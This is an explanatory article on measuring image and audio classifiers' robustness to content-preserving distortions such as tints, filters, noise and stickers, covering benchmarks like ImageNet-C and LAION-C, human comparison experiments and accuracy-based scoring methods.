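# Testing Image and Audio Classifiers under Distortions That Change Low-Level Statistics but Keep the Content

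## What the test measures and the signals it changes

A classifier is a program that assigns an input, such as a photograph or a sound recording, one label from a fixed list. One way to test a classifier is to change properties of its inputs that don't affect the correct label, and count how many of its answers stay correct. For example, an orange tint over a photograph of a dog changes almost every number in the image file, and playing a dog's bark through a cheap loudspeaker changes almost every number in the recording. A person can still identify the dog in both cases, and the test measures whether the classifier can too.

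Van Dyck and Gruber (2020), in *Seeing eye-to-eye?*, taught 65 people and three neural networks (classifiers that learn from labelled examples) to tell apart seven kinds of ape, monkey and lemur, then laid full-strength red, green or blue over new photographs. People's median accuracy was 85.71% on natural photographs and 80.95% on the coloured ones. The networks, designs from 2012 to 2015, scored between 76% and 81% on natural photographs, but on the coloured ones AlexNet scored 38.10%, GoogLeNet 52.38% and ResNet-50 23.81%. Only 21 photographs were coloured, so one photograph changes a network's score by almost five points, but the drops were far larger. For milder colour changes, Geirhos, Medina Temme and colleagues (2018), in *Generalisation in humans and deep neural networks*, found people and networks about equally good on greyscale images and on images with opponent colours, in a task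 with 16 broad categories such as dog, car and chair.

In *From sound to source*, filters that removed part of the frequency range impaired listeners' recognition of everyday sounds the most, while echoing rooms impaired it only slightly. So a person will recognise the bark only if the loudspeaker reproduces enough of its frequency range.

### Images, sounds and their low-level statistics

Developers train a classifier on inputs with known labels and hold back others as a test set. Accuracy is the share of test inputs that the classifier labels correctly. Many of the image experiments use ImageNet, which has 1.2 million training photographs in 1,000 categories and another 50,000 for checking.

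A computer stores a colour photograph as three grids of numbers, for red, green and blue light, usually on a scale from 0 to 255. Multiplying the red grid by 1.2 and the blue grid by 0.6 can give the photograph an orange tint. A grey pixel with the values 120, 120, 120 then becomes 144, 120, 72. The dog's outline stays where it was, because it lies where neighbouring pixels differ.

Low-level statistics are quantities one can compute from these numbers without recognising anything. The simplest is the channel mean, the average of one grid; the tint just described lowers the blue mean by 40%. The average of a greyscale version of the picture is its mean brightness, which has little to do with content. For example, half the photographs in *You won't believe what this guy is doing with the potato* show a person performing an action with a suitable object and half with an unsuitable one, and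 the mean grey levels of the two halves were 146.10 and 145.80.

Contrast measures how far the pixel values spread around their mean. One common version is root-mean-square contrast, which *Low-Level Contrast Statistics of Natural Images Can Modulate the Frequency of Event-Related* defines as the standard deviation of the pixel values divided by their mean. If half the pixels of a grey picture have the value 50 and half 150, the mean is 100, the standard deviation is 50 and the contrast is 0.5. Adding 50 to every pixel raises the mean to 150 and lowers the contrast to 0.33. Multiplying every pixel by 1.5 also raises the mean to 150 but leaves the contrast at 0.5, so the two changes are different distortions even though both brighten the picture equally on average.

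A histogram counts how many pixels have each value. It ignores their positions, as do the mean and the contrast, so shuffling the pixels at random leaves all three unchanged but makes the picture unrecognizable. The power spectrum carries more information about layout. Any picture is a sum of wave patterns of light and dark, from broad bands to fine ripples, and the power spectrum records the strength of each. Blur weakens the fine ripples. The spectrum omits the phase, which is where the crests of each wave fall. *Spatial frequency equalization does not prevent spatial–numerical associations* gave every picture the same average spectrum but kept each picture's own phase, and also matched the histograms. Vision scientists routinely make such adjustments so that differences in brightness or spectrum cannot explain their results. *SHINE_color* (Dal Ben, 2023) describes a toolbox for doing this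 with colour images.

A sound file holds a sequence of numbers, called samples, each recording the air pressure at the microphone at one instant. At 16,000 samples a second, a bark of 242 milliseconds, the duration listed in *The Dog Soundscape*, becomes 3,872 numbers. The frequency spectrum shows how much energy the recording has at each pitch, measured in hertz (vibrations per second). The main band runs from 345 to 947 hertz for the bark and from 47 to 188 hertz for a growl, so a loudspeaker that reproduces nothing below 200 hertz would reproduce most of the bark but little of the growl.

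A spectrogram shows when each sound in a recording happened, which a spectrum of the whole recording does not. The software cuts the recording into short overlapping slices, computes the spectrum of each, and sets the results side by side, with time running across and frequency running up. The bark appears as a brief upright patch about a quarter of a second wide, and the cheap loudspeaker darkens the patch's lowest rows without moving it. Many audio classifiers work on such a grid. The sound experiment in *Certified Defense to Image Transformations via Randomized Smoothing* (2020) converts each one-second recording into a compact form of spectrogram and classifies it as though it were an image.

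The peak level of a recording is its largest sample value, ignoring the sign. Turning up the volume by β decibels multiplies every sample by $10^{\beta/20}$, so 6 decibels roughly doubles the peak and 20 decibels multiplies it by ten. The relative strengths of the frequencies stay the same. If the file stores samples as whole numbers, however, the computer rounds each new one, which adds a slight error that the formula leaves out.

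### The average case and the worst case

Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019), in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, gave the test its usual definition. Let $f$ be the classifier, $x$ an input with correct label $y$, drawn from the ordinary test distribution $\mathcal{D}$, and $c$ a distortion drawn from a set $C$. The corruption robustness of $f$ is

$$\mathbb{E}_{c\sim C}\big[\mathbb{P}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}}(f(c(x))=y)\big].$$

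The inner part is the classifier's accuracy under one distortion, and the outer part averages that accuracy over the set. Strictly, the average should weight each distortion by how often it occurs in the world. If a classifier scores 80% on tinted images and 50% on blurred ones, its average is 65% with equal weights and 77% if tints are nine times as common as blur. Nobody knows these frequencies, and benchmarks usually give each distortion the same weight. The definition also assumes that $y$ is still the right label for $c(x)$.

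Adversarial robustness is accuracy in the worst case. Hendrycks and Dietterich write it as

$$\min_{\|\delta\|_p<b}\mathbb{P}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}}(f(x+\delta)=y),$$

where $\delta$ is a pattern of small numbers added to the input and $b$ is a limit on its size. An attacker looks for the pattern that does this particular classifier the most harm. As printed, the formula has one pattern serving for all inputs. Attackers usually search afresh for each input, which lets them do much more damage.

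Suppose a classifier labels ten clean photographs correctly and is then tested on them under four permitted changes. Each change makes it mislabel two photographs, with no photograph mislabeled under more than one change. Accuracy is 80% under each change, so the average is also 80%. An attacker who can choose a different change for each photograph can cause eight errors, which leaves a worst-case accuracy of 20%. The two figures differ only because of how the change is chosen. Real attackers choose from far more than four changes.

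The measure that matters depends on who or what causes the distortion. In *Understanding How Image Quality Affects Deep Neural Networks*, Dodge and Karam (2016) argued that a network in ordinary use is unlikely to encounter carefully chosen noise and much more likely to encounter flaws from cameras, transmission and storage. This is a good argument for a wildlife camera but a weak one for a content filter, because people trying to evade the filter have a reason to search for distortions that fool it.

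Researchers still use this division, and *AR2* (2025) presents the two as the main types of robustness that people study. *Suppress and Diversify* (2026) adds that they look different, since adversarial patterns are typically fine, meaningless noise, while fog or blur changes the structure of the whole image. That is often true, but the 2019 definition doesn't depend on appearance. Under that definition, a distortion is non-adversarial if the experimenter fixes it without reference to the classifier. The averaged formula is also used beyond classifiers. *AgentHijack* (2026) applies it to programs that operate a computer for a user, averaging their success at tasks over faults in the environment. In that paper, "adversarial" refers to risky tasks, such as ones that leak private data, rather than to small patterns added to an input.

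### The procedure

The experimenter begins by choosing the distortions and their strengths. According to *A Causal Framework for Aligning Image Quality Metrics and Deep Neural Network* (2025), a distorted image is determined by the clean image, the type of distortion and its severity. The experimenter controls the last two, so the cause of a change in accuracy is known, which is seldom true with photographs that simply came out badly. The distortions usually imitate particular equipment or a particular setting. For sound, *A Study on Robustness to Perturbations for Representations of Environmental Sound* (2022) uses filters to imitate cheap microphones. Its low-pass filter removes everything above 8,000 hertz at the mildest setting and everything above 400 hertz at the harshest. The study also tests changes in volume and room echo. For images, Dodge and Karam chose five distortions, including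 blur at nine strengths and noise at ten. They started JPEG compression at quality 20 because early trials had shown no significant loss of accuracy between 100 and 20.

Next, the experimenter applies each distortion at each strength to inputs that the classifier did not see in training. Dodge and Karam used ten photographs from each of ImageNet's 1,000 categories and about fifty distortion settings, which gives about half a million distorted images. The experimenter distorts the raw image or waveform before any conversion that is part of the classifier, such as computing a spectrogram. Saving the result can add further distortion. Hendrycks and Dietterich distribute their images as lightly compressed JPEG files, so their noisy images also contain slight compression artifacts.

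The test does not change the classifier. Dodge and Karam, for example, used networks with the weights their developers had published. Hendrycks and Dietterich discourage training on the test distortions, and want researchers who do it to say so, because training on a distortion raises the score for that distortion. Networks that Geirhos and colleagues trained on one kind of distorted image did better than people on that same kind.

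The last step is to compare the result with clean accuracy, ideally measured on the same inputs. A classifier that labels 72% of the tinted photographs correctly has lost 18 percentage points if it scored 90% on the untinted originals, but only one point if it scored 73%. The ape and monkey experiment made a weaker comparison because van Dyck and Gruber added the colour to different photographs from the natural ones they tested, and had also used the natural ones to decide when to stop training the networks. Harder pictures could explain some of the measured fall from 76% to 24%, but hardly all of it.

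### Where the practice came from

Speech researchers were running such tests long before image researchers. NOISEX-92, which Steeneken (1993) helped to document, was a controlled experiment in recognising spoken digits with a range of noises added. The test set that became standard, Aurora 2, dates from 2000. *What's the difference?* (Meyer, 2013) describes it as strings of one to seven spoken digits, clean or mixed with street, restaurant, car and other noises, plus a set filtered to sound like a telephone line. Developers could train their recognisers on clean speech alone or on both clean and noisy speech. *Experimental Framework for the Performance Evaluation of Speech Recognition Front-ends* (Hirsch, 2001) moved the approach from digits to a vocabulary of 5,000 words.

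*Evaluation of the SPLICE Algorithm on the Aurora2 Database* (Droppo, Deng and Acero, 2001) reports a speech recogniser's accuracy on clean recordings and at each noise level, a format that later became familiar in tests on images. The recogniser was trained on clean speech and used a method for removing noise. It got 99.02% of the words right in clean recordings, 91.56% when the speech was 10 decibels stronger than the noise, 53.44% when the two were equally strong, and 20.48% when the noise was 5 decibels stronger.

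Meyer compared a speech recogniser with ten listeners and found an early case in which changing only the spectrum caused errors. When speech and noise were equally strong, people recognised 96.0% of the words in telephone-filtered recordings. The recogniser was trained on mixed speech, which included the same subway noise without the filter, but it recognised only 38.3%, its lowest score among the five noise conditions. Meyer concluded that recognisers needed to become insensitive to such filtering. When trained only on clean speech, the same recogniser scored 14.2% on the filtered recordings, its highest score among the five conditions, so the filter stood out as a weakness only after training had reduced some of the errors caused by noise.

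Dodge and Karam described their 2016 study as the first large-scale test of deep networks on natural images with several types and levels of distortion. The four networks they tested lost accuracy quickly under blur and noise, but lost little under reduced contrast or all but the heaviest compression. At one high noise level, their average accuracy was below 20% on images that people could still recognise easily. *Comparing deep neural networks against humans* (2017) reported a laboratory comparison of networks with people, using images shown for 200 milliseconds with changes in colour, contrast and noise. Geirhos and colleagues extended this comparison to twelve distortions and 82,880 human trials.

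Hendrycks and Dietterich then introduced ImageNet-C, a standard set of fifteen distortions at five severities each. They cited speech research as a field that already put everyday distortions ahead of adversarial ones. An earlier version of their paper, *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Surface Variations* (Hendrycks and Dietterich, 2018), included a second test, built from icons, that varied an object's style and surface statistics but kept the structure of its class. In the 2019 version, they replaced this test with sequences of slightly changing images to measure whether a classifier keeps giving the same answer, right or wrong.

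## When a distortion preserves the focal content

The definition of corruption robustness assumes that the label of a clean input is still correct after the distortion. If a blur is so strong that a dog and a chair look the same, wrong answers are not evidence of a weakness in the classifier. An experimenter therefore needs a way to tell whether the distortion has preserved the focal content, which is the object or sound that the label names.

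### Two requirements

*Measuring the tendency of CNNs to Learn Surface Statistical Regularities* (Jo and Bengio, 2017) gives two conditions for a suitable change to a set of images. People must be able to recognise the object almost exactly as well as in the original, and the surface statistics must be clearly different. A classifier that identifies the object itself can then do the task on both sets, while one that depends on surface statistics may fail on the changed set. Jo and Bengio used filtered images to look for such failures.

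They added that a good change produces a gap in accuracy. This criterion suits a search for weaknesses, but an experimenter who wants to know how well a classifier copes with distortions should not use it, because discarding every distortion that classifiers withstand would make every classifier look fragile.

*LAION-C* (Li, Klein and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark of six artificial distortions, expresses the idea in terms of probability. $P(X)$ is the distribution of inputs, or how often each possible image occurs. $P(Y\mid X)$ is the distribution of labels given the input, which for a clear photograph of a dog puts nearly all the probability on "dog". A suitable distortion changes $P(X)$ but not $P(Y\mid X)$, which statisticians call covariate shift. For example, orange photographs are rare in most collections, so tinting every test image orange changes $P(X)$, but $P(Y\mid X)$ stays the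 same because an orange photograph of a dog still shows a dog.

In symbols, a distortion $c$ preserves the label of an input $x$ when

$$P(Y\mid c(x)) = P(Y\mid x).$$

A distortion can fail to preserve the focal content by making inputs from different classes indistinguishable. Suppose a blur turns photographs of wolves and huskies into the same smears, and the two animals are equally common in the test set. Nobody can then label the smears with more than 50% accuracy. A distortion can also turn an input into a convincing example of another class, so that a careful observer confidently gives an answer that the experimenter counts as wrong.

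Jo and Bengio's wording depends on what people can recognise, while the probability condition depends on what information the input contains. Most distortions meet both conditions or neither, but some meet only one.

### Hard cases

A photographic negative replaces each pixel value $v$ with $255-v$. Applying the operation again restores the original exactly, so the negative loses no information and meets the probability condition, at least for an observer who knows how to undo it. Every outline also stays in place, and every wave pattern in the picture keeps its strength. But Jo and Bengio preferred filtering because earlier vision research had found that people have more trouble recognising objects in negatives. If a classifier does worse on negatives, part of the drop may reflect a difficulty that people share.

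Changing the colours in an image may not preserve the label when colour helps to determine it. Budgerigars, for example, come in green and blue varieties. A strong blue tint over a photograph of a green budgerigar leaves the labels "bird" and "budgerigar" correct, but can make the bird look like the blue variety. If the photograph includes a white wall, the wall also turns blue, and a person may use this to work out the feathers' original colour. A close-up of the feathers lacks this clue, so the same tint can preserve the variety in one photograph but not in another.

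Similarly, adding the echo of a church to a bark recorded in a living room leaves the label "dog" correct. But if the task is to identify the type of room, the focal content is the echo rather than the bark, and "living room" is no longer a fair answer because the recording now contains the reflections of both rooms.

Clipping a recording can make one label in a list wrong while leaving another correct. Guitar amplifiers produce distortion largely by clipping the signal, so a clipped recording of a clean electric guitar sounds close to a distorted one. The label "guitar" is still correct after clipping, but "clean guitar" is not. If the recording was already labeled "distorted guitar", that label also stays correct, because clipping only adds more of the same effect.

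A low-pass filter can preserve one sound while removing another. The harshest filter in the environmental sound study described earlier cuts frequencies above 400 hertz. Most of a dog's growl passes through it, but a field cricket chirps at several thousand hertz, so the filter removes nearly all of the chirp and leaves the background noise. Even a better classifier could then answer "cricket" only by guessing from the background. At the study's mildest setting, 8,000 hertz, both animals remain audible.

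Jo and Bengio met the same problem with images and had to find a suitable filter strength for each dataset. Two of their datasets contain 32 by 32 pixel colour pictures. For SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers, they kept only the wave patterns that repeat up to about four times across the picture. For CIFAR-10, which has ten classes of animals and vehicles, they had to keep patterns with up to eleven repeats. They left out MNIST, a set of handwritten digits on an empty background, because the same type of filtering made its digits hard to recognise. Their evidence that people could still recognise the objects was a selection of sample pictures.

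Whether a distortion preserves the focal content therefore depends on its type and strength, the labels and the inputs. Distortions that are safe for testing classifiers that name animals need to be checked again before anyone uses them to test classifiers that identify plumage or rooms.

Whether a distortion preserves the content can also be a matter of degree. Developers often distort training images to make them more varied, and normally keep the original label. In *Combined Image Data Augmentations diminish the benefits of Adaptive Label Smoothing*, Siedel, Gupta and colleagues (2025) point out that strong distortions can make that label wrong or uncertain. One of their remedies is to lower the label's confidence to match human accuracy. If people recognise 80% of images rotated by a certain angle, a training image of a dog rotated by that angle is labelled "dog" with a confidence of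 0.8. They found suitable human data for rotation, covering, contrast and noise, but none for changes in colour strength, sharpening, posterising (reducing the number of tones) or solarising (inverting only the bright tones). Experimenters who say that the content survives these last four distortions are often relying on personal judgement.

### Changing pixels and covering them

A tint changes every pixel but keeps some information about the object in each one, whereas a sticker completely replaces some pixels and leaves the rest unchanged. Both can lower accuracy, but the sticker does so by covering parts of the object, so the classifier can use only the remaining parts or the surroundings. A low score under stickers is therefore weak evidence that a classifier depends on colour or texture.

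Some distortions in ImageNet-C cover parts of the image, and others don't. Its brightness and contrast distortions cover nothing, but Hendrycks and Dietterich describe snow as visually obstructive. A thin layer of fog mostly lightens the picture and lowers its contrast, but a thick layer hides the object.

LAION-C is also mixed. Its luminance checkerboard divides the picture into a grid of 14 by 14 squares and alternately brightens and darkens them. This changes local brightness and adds artificial edges, but covers nothing. Three other distortions break up the picture:

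- Mosaic replaces each tile with a different photograph that has a similar average colour.
- Vertical lines redraws the picture as short, bent line segments in the original colours.
- Glitched moves regions sideways and shifts the red, green and blue grids out of line.

The remaining two distortions cover the object, one with geometric shapes and the other with stickers (small patches cut from other photographs). Li and colleagues found that stickers hide 66% of the object on average at the mildest level and 92% at the strongest, while shapes hide 62% and 93%. Stickers also add pieces of other objects, so a classifier may correctly recognise something in the picture that isn't the labelled object. Pooling the sticker and checkerboard scores would mix a test of recognising fragments with a test of coping with uneven light.

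### Setting the strength

Most distortions preserve the content when they are weak and destroy it when they are strong. Hendrycks and Dietterich gave each distortion in ImageNet-C five fixed levels of severity, with some random variation within a level, so that each foggy image, for example, has its own cloud. The levels are ordered within one distortion, but level 3 of fog need not be as hard as level 3 of brightness. Hendrycks and Dietterich acknowledged this and compensated by scoring a classifier's errors against those of AlexNet, an older network. Xu, Dickens and colleagues (2026), in *Do Machines Fail Like Humans?*, object that this replaces one arbitrary scale with another, because AlexNet has its own peculiarities.

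The same setting can also have opposite effects on two images. *Assessing Visually-Continuous Corruption Robustness of Neural Networks Relative to Human Performance* (Shen, Hu and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of brightening, which makes objects harder to see in a bright photograph and easier to see in a dark one. Suppose the setting adds 100 to every pixel value. Values from 180 to 240 in a bright photograph all pass the limit of 255, so the picture turns plain white. Values from 20 to 80 in a dark photograph become 120 to 180, and the detail is easier to make out.

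LAION-C raised the top distortion level until either people or the network ViT-B did no better than chance (6.25% with 16 classes), and chose the other levels so that accuracy would fall gradually. This leaves room for better classifiers to show an improvement. But wherever people are at chance, the test no longer meets the requirement that people can recognise the object. Tuning to ViT-B also makes the levels depend partly on that classifier's weaknesses, so similar networks may score lower than they would have on levels chosen independently.

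Xu and colleagues built a scale from human accuracy alone. They convert each accuracy $p$ to its logit, $\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$, which spreads out the values near 0% and 100%, and then compute

$$\Delta = \frac{\bar l_d-\bar l_{ud}}{s_{ud}}.$$

Here $\bar l_d$ is people's mean logit on the distorted images, and $\bar l_{ud}$ and $s_{ud}$ are the mean and standard deviation of their logits on the undistorted ones. For instance, accuracies of 95% on undistorted images and 80% on distorted ones correspond to mean logits of 2.94 and 1.39. If the standard deviation is 0.5, the score is about −3.1. A blur and a loss of contrast with the same score are equally hard for people, whatever their settings.

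Xu and colleagues applied this to published human answers for 65 combinations of distortion and strength. People did significantly better than chance on 54 of them. A statistical grouping of the scores gave four bands of difficulty, and the hardest band contained exactly the conditions in which people were at chance. An experimenter can meet the requirement about people by dropping that band. Which classes people confused with each other depended more on the difficulty of the image than on the type of distortion. The main weakness of the scale is that it covers only settings that have been tested on people, and here each condition had only four participants.

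Shen and colleagues avoid fixed levels. They use a formula called Visual Information Fidelity (VIF), which estimates how much of the visual information in an image $x$ survives in its distorted version $x'$. The visual change is

$$\Delta_v(x,x')=\max(0,\,1-\mathrm{VIF}(x,x')),$$

which runs from 0 for an intact image to 1 for one with no visual information left. The experimenter picks distortion settings at random across their whole range, computes $\Delta_v$ for each resulting image, and groups images with the same value. The accuracy in each group gives one point, and a smooth falling curve $s_a(v)$ joins the points. The final score is the area under the curve,

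$$\hat{\mathcal R}_a=\int_0^1 s_a(v)\,dv,$$

or the average accuracy over all degrees of visual change.

ImageNet-C has large gaps on this scale. Shen and colleagues divided the scale into 40 equal intervals and counted those with at least 20 images. ImageNet-C covered 59% of the intervals for brightness and only 33% for motion blur. For Gaussian noise, which adds a random amount to each pixel, nearly all its images lay in the more damaged half of the scale. This affected how networks ranked. One network beat a closely related one on ImageNet-C's Gaussian noise but did worse when the test covered the full range.

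A quality formula takes less work than an experiment with people, but using one doesn't make different distortions equally hard. In Shen and colleagues' data, human accuracy began to fall at different values of $\Delta_v$ for different distortions. Siedel and colleagues compared five other image-similarity measures with human and network accuracy. Some followed geometric changes better, others followed colour changes better, and none worked consistently across all types. VIF applies only to changes in pixel values, so it can't measure how severe a rotation is.

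### Checks with people

An experiment with people is the most direct test of whether they can still recognise the content. Geirhos and colleagues designed their 2018 comparison to give people and networks similar conditions. Each image appeared for 200 milliseconds, followed by a 200-millisecond noise pattern to limit further processing in the brain, since the networks passed each image through their layers only once. The observer then had 1.5 seconds to click on one of 16 broad categories. The networks classified images into 1,000 ImageNet categories, so the researchers added up the probabilities within each broad category, such as those for breeds of dog, and took the largest total as the network's answer. Each experiment had between three and six observers, and most had 1,280 trials per observer.

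People did better than the three networks, which were designs from 2014 and 2015, on every distortion except the minor colour changes. People's lead was small at low contrast, on images with equalised power spectra, and on images with shifted phases. It was larger under uniform noise, blur, high-pass filtering (which keeps only fine detail), rotation and a family of warping effects. People's answers also stayed spread across the 16 categories, whereas ResNet-152 classified almost every image as "bottle" under strong noise.

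The small number of observers is less of a concern because each gave many answers and viewed the images in a dark room from a fixed distance. The choice of images favoured the networks, which had already trained on the clean versions in ImageNet's training set, but they still performed worse than people on most of the distortions.

Shen and colleagues kept the 16 categories and the 200 milliseconds but recruited 7,718 people online. After removing participants who failed their checks, they had about 70,000 answers on distorted images and 50,000 on originals. Their 14 distortions included brightness, shifts in hue and saturation, and random colour changes, so some human data on colour exists. Human accuracy fell slowly as image quality declined, then dropped quickly past a turning point. None of the networks matched people's accuracy over the full range, and the gap was largest for blur. Under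 Gaussian noise, the three best networks overtook people once $\Delta_v$ exceeded 0.85.

People's accuracy followed nearly the same curve for four kinds of noise, and their curves for five kinds of blur were also similar. An experimenter could therefore reuse human results from one kind of noise for another. This doesn't work for networks, which did better under uniform noise than under Gaussian noise at high noise levels.

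LAION-C added a laboratory comparison of people with newer models. Li and colleagues grouped 285 ImageNet categories into 16 classes, selected 273 photographs for each class, and applied six distortions at five levels each, producing about 131,000 images. Nineteen people completed 600 trials each. They saw each image for 2.5 seconds, much longer than in 2018, and then had 2 seconds to answer. Li and colleagues tested 58 vision models, along with GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro, two general-purpose systems from 2024.

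The table shows percent accuracy, averaged over the five levels. The last column gives the highest score among the 18 models for which the paper lists full results. The model with that score differs from row to row.

| Distortion | Average person | Best person | Best listed model |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Mosaic | 50.8 | 58.0 | 53.6 |
| Vertical lines | 43.6 | 55.3 | 58.2 |
| Glitched | 71.0 | 78.7 | 78.2 |
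| Luminance checkerboard | 53.1 | 63.4 | 98.6 |
| Geometric shapes | 34.3 | 40.4 | 81.0 |
| Stickers | 29.1 | 35.7 | 53.4 |

Li and colleagues conclude that the best models now match or outperform the best people. The scores are close on the three distortions that break up the picture, with the best person still ahead on mosaics. Each participant saw only two of the distortions, so the best person is the best of about six, while the best model comes from a much larger group. That difference could account for a gap of a few points, but not for the 35-point gap on the checkerboard.

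The average person also recognised only 29% of the images with stickers. If preserving the content means that people can still recognise the object, much of the sticker part of LAION-C doesn't preserve it. These images are still a useful test of how models cope with strange inputs, but a model that gets them wrong isn't missing something obvious to people.

Equal accuracy can also hide different mistakes. Error consistency measures whether two observers fail on the same images:

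$$\kappa=\frac{p_o-p_e}{1-p_e},$$

where $p_o$ is the share of images on which both are right or both are wrong, and $p_e$ is the share expected if their mistakes were unrelated. Suppose a person gets 60% of the images right and a model 70%. With unrelated mistakes, both would be right on 42% of the images and both wrong on 12%, so $p_e$ is 0.54. If they actually agree on 70%, $\kappa$ is about 0.35. A value of 1 means that they fail on exactly the same images, and 0 means no more overlap than chance would give.

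On LAION-C, $\kappa$ between people and models ranged from 0 to 0.4, although a figure caption in the paper gives 0.15 to 0.45. Li and colleagues take this as evidence that the models reach their high scores by methods unlike those of people. Testing this interpretation requires comparing people with each other, because people don't all fail on the same images either. LAION-C's data don't allow this comparison, since only one person classified each image. Xu and colleagues made the comparison on other data and found that, at moderate difficulty, people's mistakes overlapped more with those of other people than with those of models for every type of distortion. Their result supports Li and colleagues' interpretation, though it comes from different distortions.

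### Retraining as a second check

People may fail on a distorted image even though it still contains enough information to determine the label. To test whether it does, an experimenter can train a classifier on distorted images and test it on new ones with the same distortion. If it is much more accurate than the original classifier, the information was there and the original classifier hadn't learned to use it.

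In 2018, Geirhos and colleagues trained networks on a set of distortions, leaving out either uniform noise or salt-and-pepper noise, which turns random pixels black or white. The networks correctly classified only 11 to 14% of images with the omitted noise, where chance was about 6%. A network trained on that noise scored above 70%, so the low scores weren't due to a lack of information in the images.

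Li and colleagues retrained a large network, ViT-H, on more than 336,000 distorted photographs from ImageNet's training set. Its accuracy rose from 88.2% to 97.8% on the luminance checkerboard, from 69.8% to 96.8% on glitched images, from 51.2% to 93.6% on vertical lines, and from 45.2% to 80.6% on mosaics. With geometric shapes it rose from 64.4% to 89.8%, and with stickers from 24.6% to 67.4%. Accuracy on undistorted photographs fell only slightly, from 99.8% to 99.2%.

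The gain on the checkerboard held up at its strongest level, where accuracy rose from 56.6% to 92.5%, so even harsh changes in local brightness left most of the information in place. The figures for covered images are less certain because the paper's level-by-level results for stickers average 45.4% before retraining and 61.0% after, which doesn't match its overall figures. At the strongest sticker level, the retrained network reached only 14.3%. This may mean that little information was left, but a retrained score is only a lower bound on the accuracy that is possible, and a better training method might have found more.

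A high score after retraining can also mislead, because the network may have learned cues that no person uses. Li and colleagues think their own network probably did. Suppose most photographs of boats show water. A network trained on images covered in stickers can learn that blue gaps between the stickers usually mean "boat", and it will then score well even when the stickers hide the boat. The label is still predictable from the image, so the probability condition holds, but the focal content is gone. An experimenter can test for this by covering the object completely and retraining on the background alone. If accuracy stays nearly as high, the first network probably didn't need the object.

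## Scoring accuracy against the clean baseline

Researchers combine a classifier's clean and distorted accuracy in several ways, and the resulting rankings can contradict one another.

Suppose three models classify the same photographs with and without an orange tint. Model A's accuracy falls from 90% to 72%, model B's from 75% to 66%, and model C's from 50% to 36%. Model A gets the most tinted photographs right but also loses the most percentage points. Model C loses fewer points than model A, although it is by far the worst on tinted photographs.

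### Four basic scores

Accuracy under distortion is the share of distorted inputs that the classifier $f$ labels correctly. For a distortion $c$ and a test set of $N$ inputs $x_i$ with labels $y_i$, it is

$$a_{\text{dist}}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathbf{1}[f(c(x_i))=y_i],$$

where the bracket equals 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Clean accuracy, $a_{\text{clean}}$, is the same average with $x_i$ in place of $c(x_i)$. The accuracy drop is $a_{\text{clean}}-a_{\text{dist}}$, and retained accuracy is $a_{\text{dist}}/a_{\text{clean}}$.

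Some right answers are lucky guesses, which a distortion can't take away. If guessing alone gives an accuracy of $g$, subtracting it from both accuracies gives retained accuracy corrected for chance:

$$\frac{a_{\text{dist}}-g}{a_{\text{clean}}-g}.$$

The last row of the table assumes ten equally common classes, so $g$ is 10%.

| Score | Model A | Model B | Model C | Order, best first |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---|
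| Accuracy under distortion | 72% | 66% | 36% | A, B, C |
| Accuracy drop (points) | 18 | 9 | 14 | B, C, A |
| Retained accuracy | 80% | 88% | 72% | B, A, C |
| Retained accuracy, corrected for chance | 77.5% | 86.2% | 65.0% | B, A, C |

Model A is the best choice for use in orange light because it is the most accurate under the tint, however much accuracy it has lost. Nguyen, Gupta and colleagues (2024), in *Predicting the Reliability of an Image Classifier under Image Distortion*, call a classifier reliable under a distortion if its accuracy stays above a threshold that the user sets. In one of their examples, a network scored 99% on clean photographs and 82% on the same photographs rotated by 20 degrees, so it is unreliable for a user who needs 95%. With a threshold of 70%, only model A would be reliable under the tint.

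The drop in accuracy measures how many extra errors the distortion causes, which is 180 per 1,000 photographs for model A and 90 for model B. An operator who already uses model A and is considering buying better lamps needs this number, because removing the tint would prevent those 180 errors.

Retained accuracy is useful for comparing tests of unequal difficulty. Suppose a model scores 90% on ten kinds of animal and 50% on 200 species of bird, and a tint lowers both scores by 14 points. The model loses 16% of its correct answers about animals but 28% of those about birds. Retained accuracy is a poor guide to which model to use, though. Model B retains more than model A but still makes more mistakes on tinted photographs.

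The correction for chance measures how much of a model's above-chance accuracy remains under distortion. It has little effect with 1,000 classes, where $g$ is 0.1%, but with four classes it lowers model C's retained accuracy from 72% to 44%. With two classes, model C's accuracy on clean photographs equals chance, so the formula divides by zero.

The number of classes is not always enough to determine $g$. If 70% of the test photographs show dogs, a program that always answers "dog" scores 70%. Balanced accuracy avoids this by averaging each class's accuracy, so the same program would score only 10% with ten classes. *On the Domain Robustness of Contrastive Vision-Language Models* (2025) uses this measure in a benchmark for specialised subjects.

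Saxena, Suglia and Minervini (2026), in *VLM-RobustBench*, measured the guessing level directly. They tested models that answer multiple-choice questions about pictures, and also gave each model the questions without the pictures. On a test with ten options per question, a random guess is right 10% of the time, but the model Qwen3-VL-4B scored about 24% from the text alone. Their relative corruption error is the drop divided by the gap between clean accuracy and this no-picture accuracy:

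$$\mathrm{RCE}=\frac{a_{\text{clean}}-a_{\text{dist}}}{a_{\text{clean}}-g}.$$

Subtracting RCE from 1 gives retained accuracy corrected for a measured $g$. The score becomes unstable when the gap between clean accuracy and $g$ is small. Qwen3-VL-4B's gap on that test was 7.1 points, so an average accuracy gain of about half a point under distortion, or two or three of the 532 questions, produced an average RCE of −6.8%.

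### ImageNet-C and its error scores

ImageNet-C contains fifteen distortions in four groups:

- Noise: Gaussian noise, which occurs in low light; shot noise, which comes from light arriving in separate particles; and impulse noise, which resembles errors in stored bits.
- Blur: defocus, frosted glass, camera motion and zoom.
- Weather: snow, frost, fog and brightness.
- Digital: contrast, elastic stretching of small regions, pixelation and JPEG compression.

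Fifteen distortions at five severities each make 75 test conditions. Hendrycks and Dietterich applied each condition to ImageNet's 50,000 validation photographs, which gives 3.75 million distorted images. They supplied four more distortions (speckle noise, Gaussian blur, spatter and changed colour saturation) so that developers could tune their methods without using the test distortions.

Their scores count errors instead of right answers. Let $e_f(c,s)$ be the error rate of classifier $f$ under distortion $c$ at severity $s$, and let $e_A(c,s)$ be AlexNet's. The corruption error for one distortion adds up the five error rates and divides by the same sum for AlexNet:

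$$\mathrm{CE}_f(c)=\frac{e_f(c,1)+e_f(c,2)+\dots+e_f(c,5)}{e_A(c,1)+e_A(c,2)+\dots+e_A(c,5)}.$$

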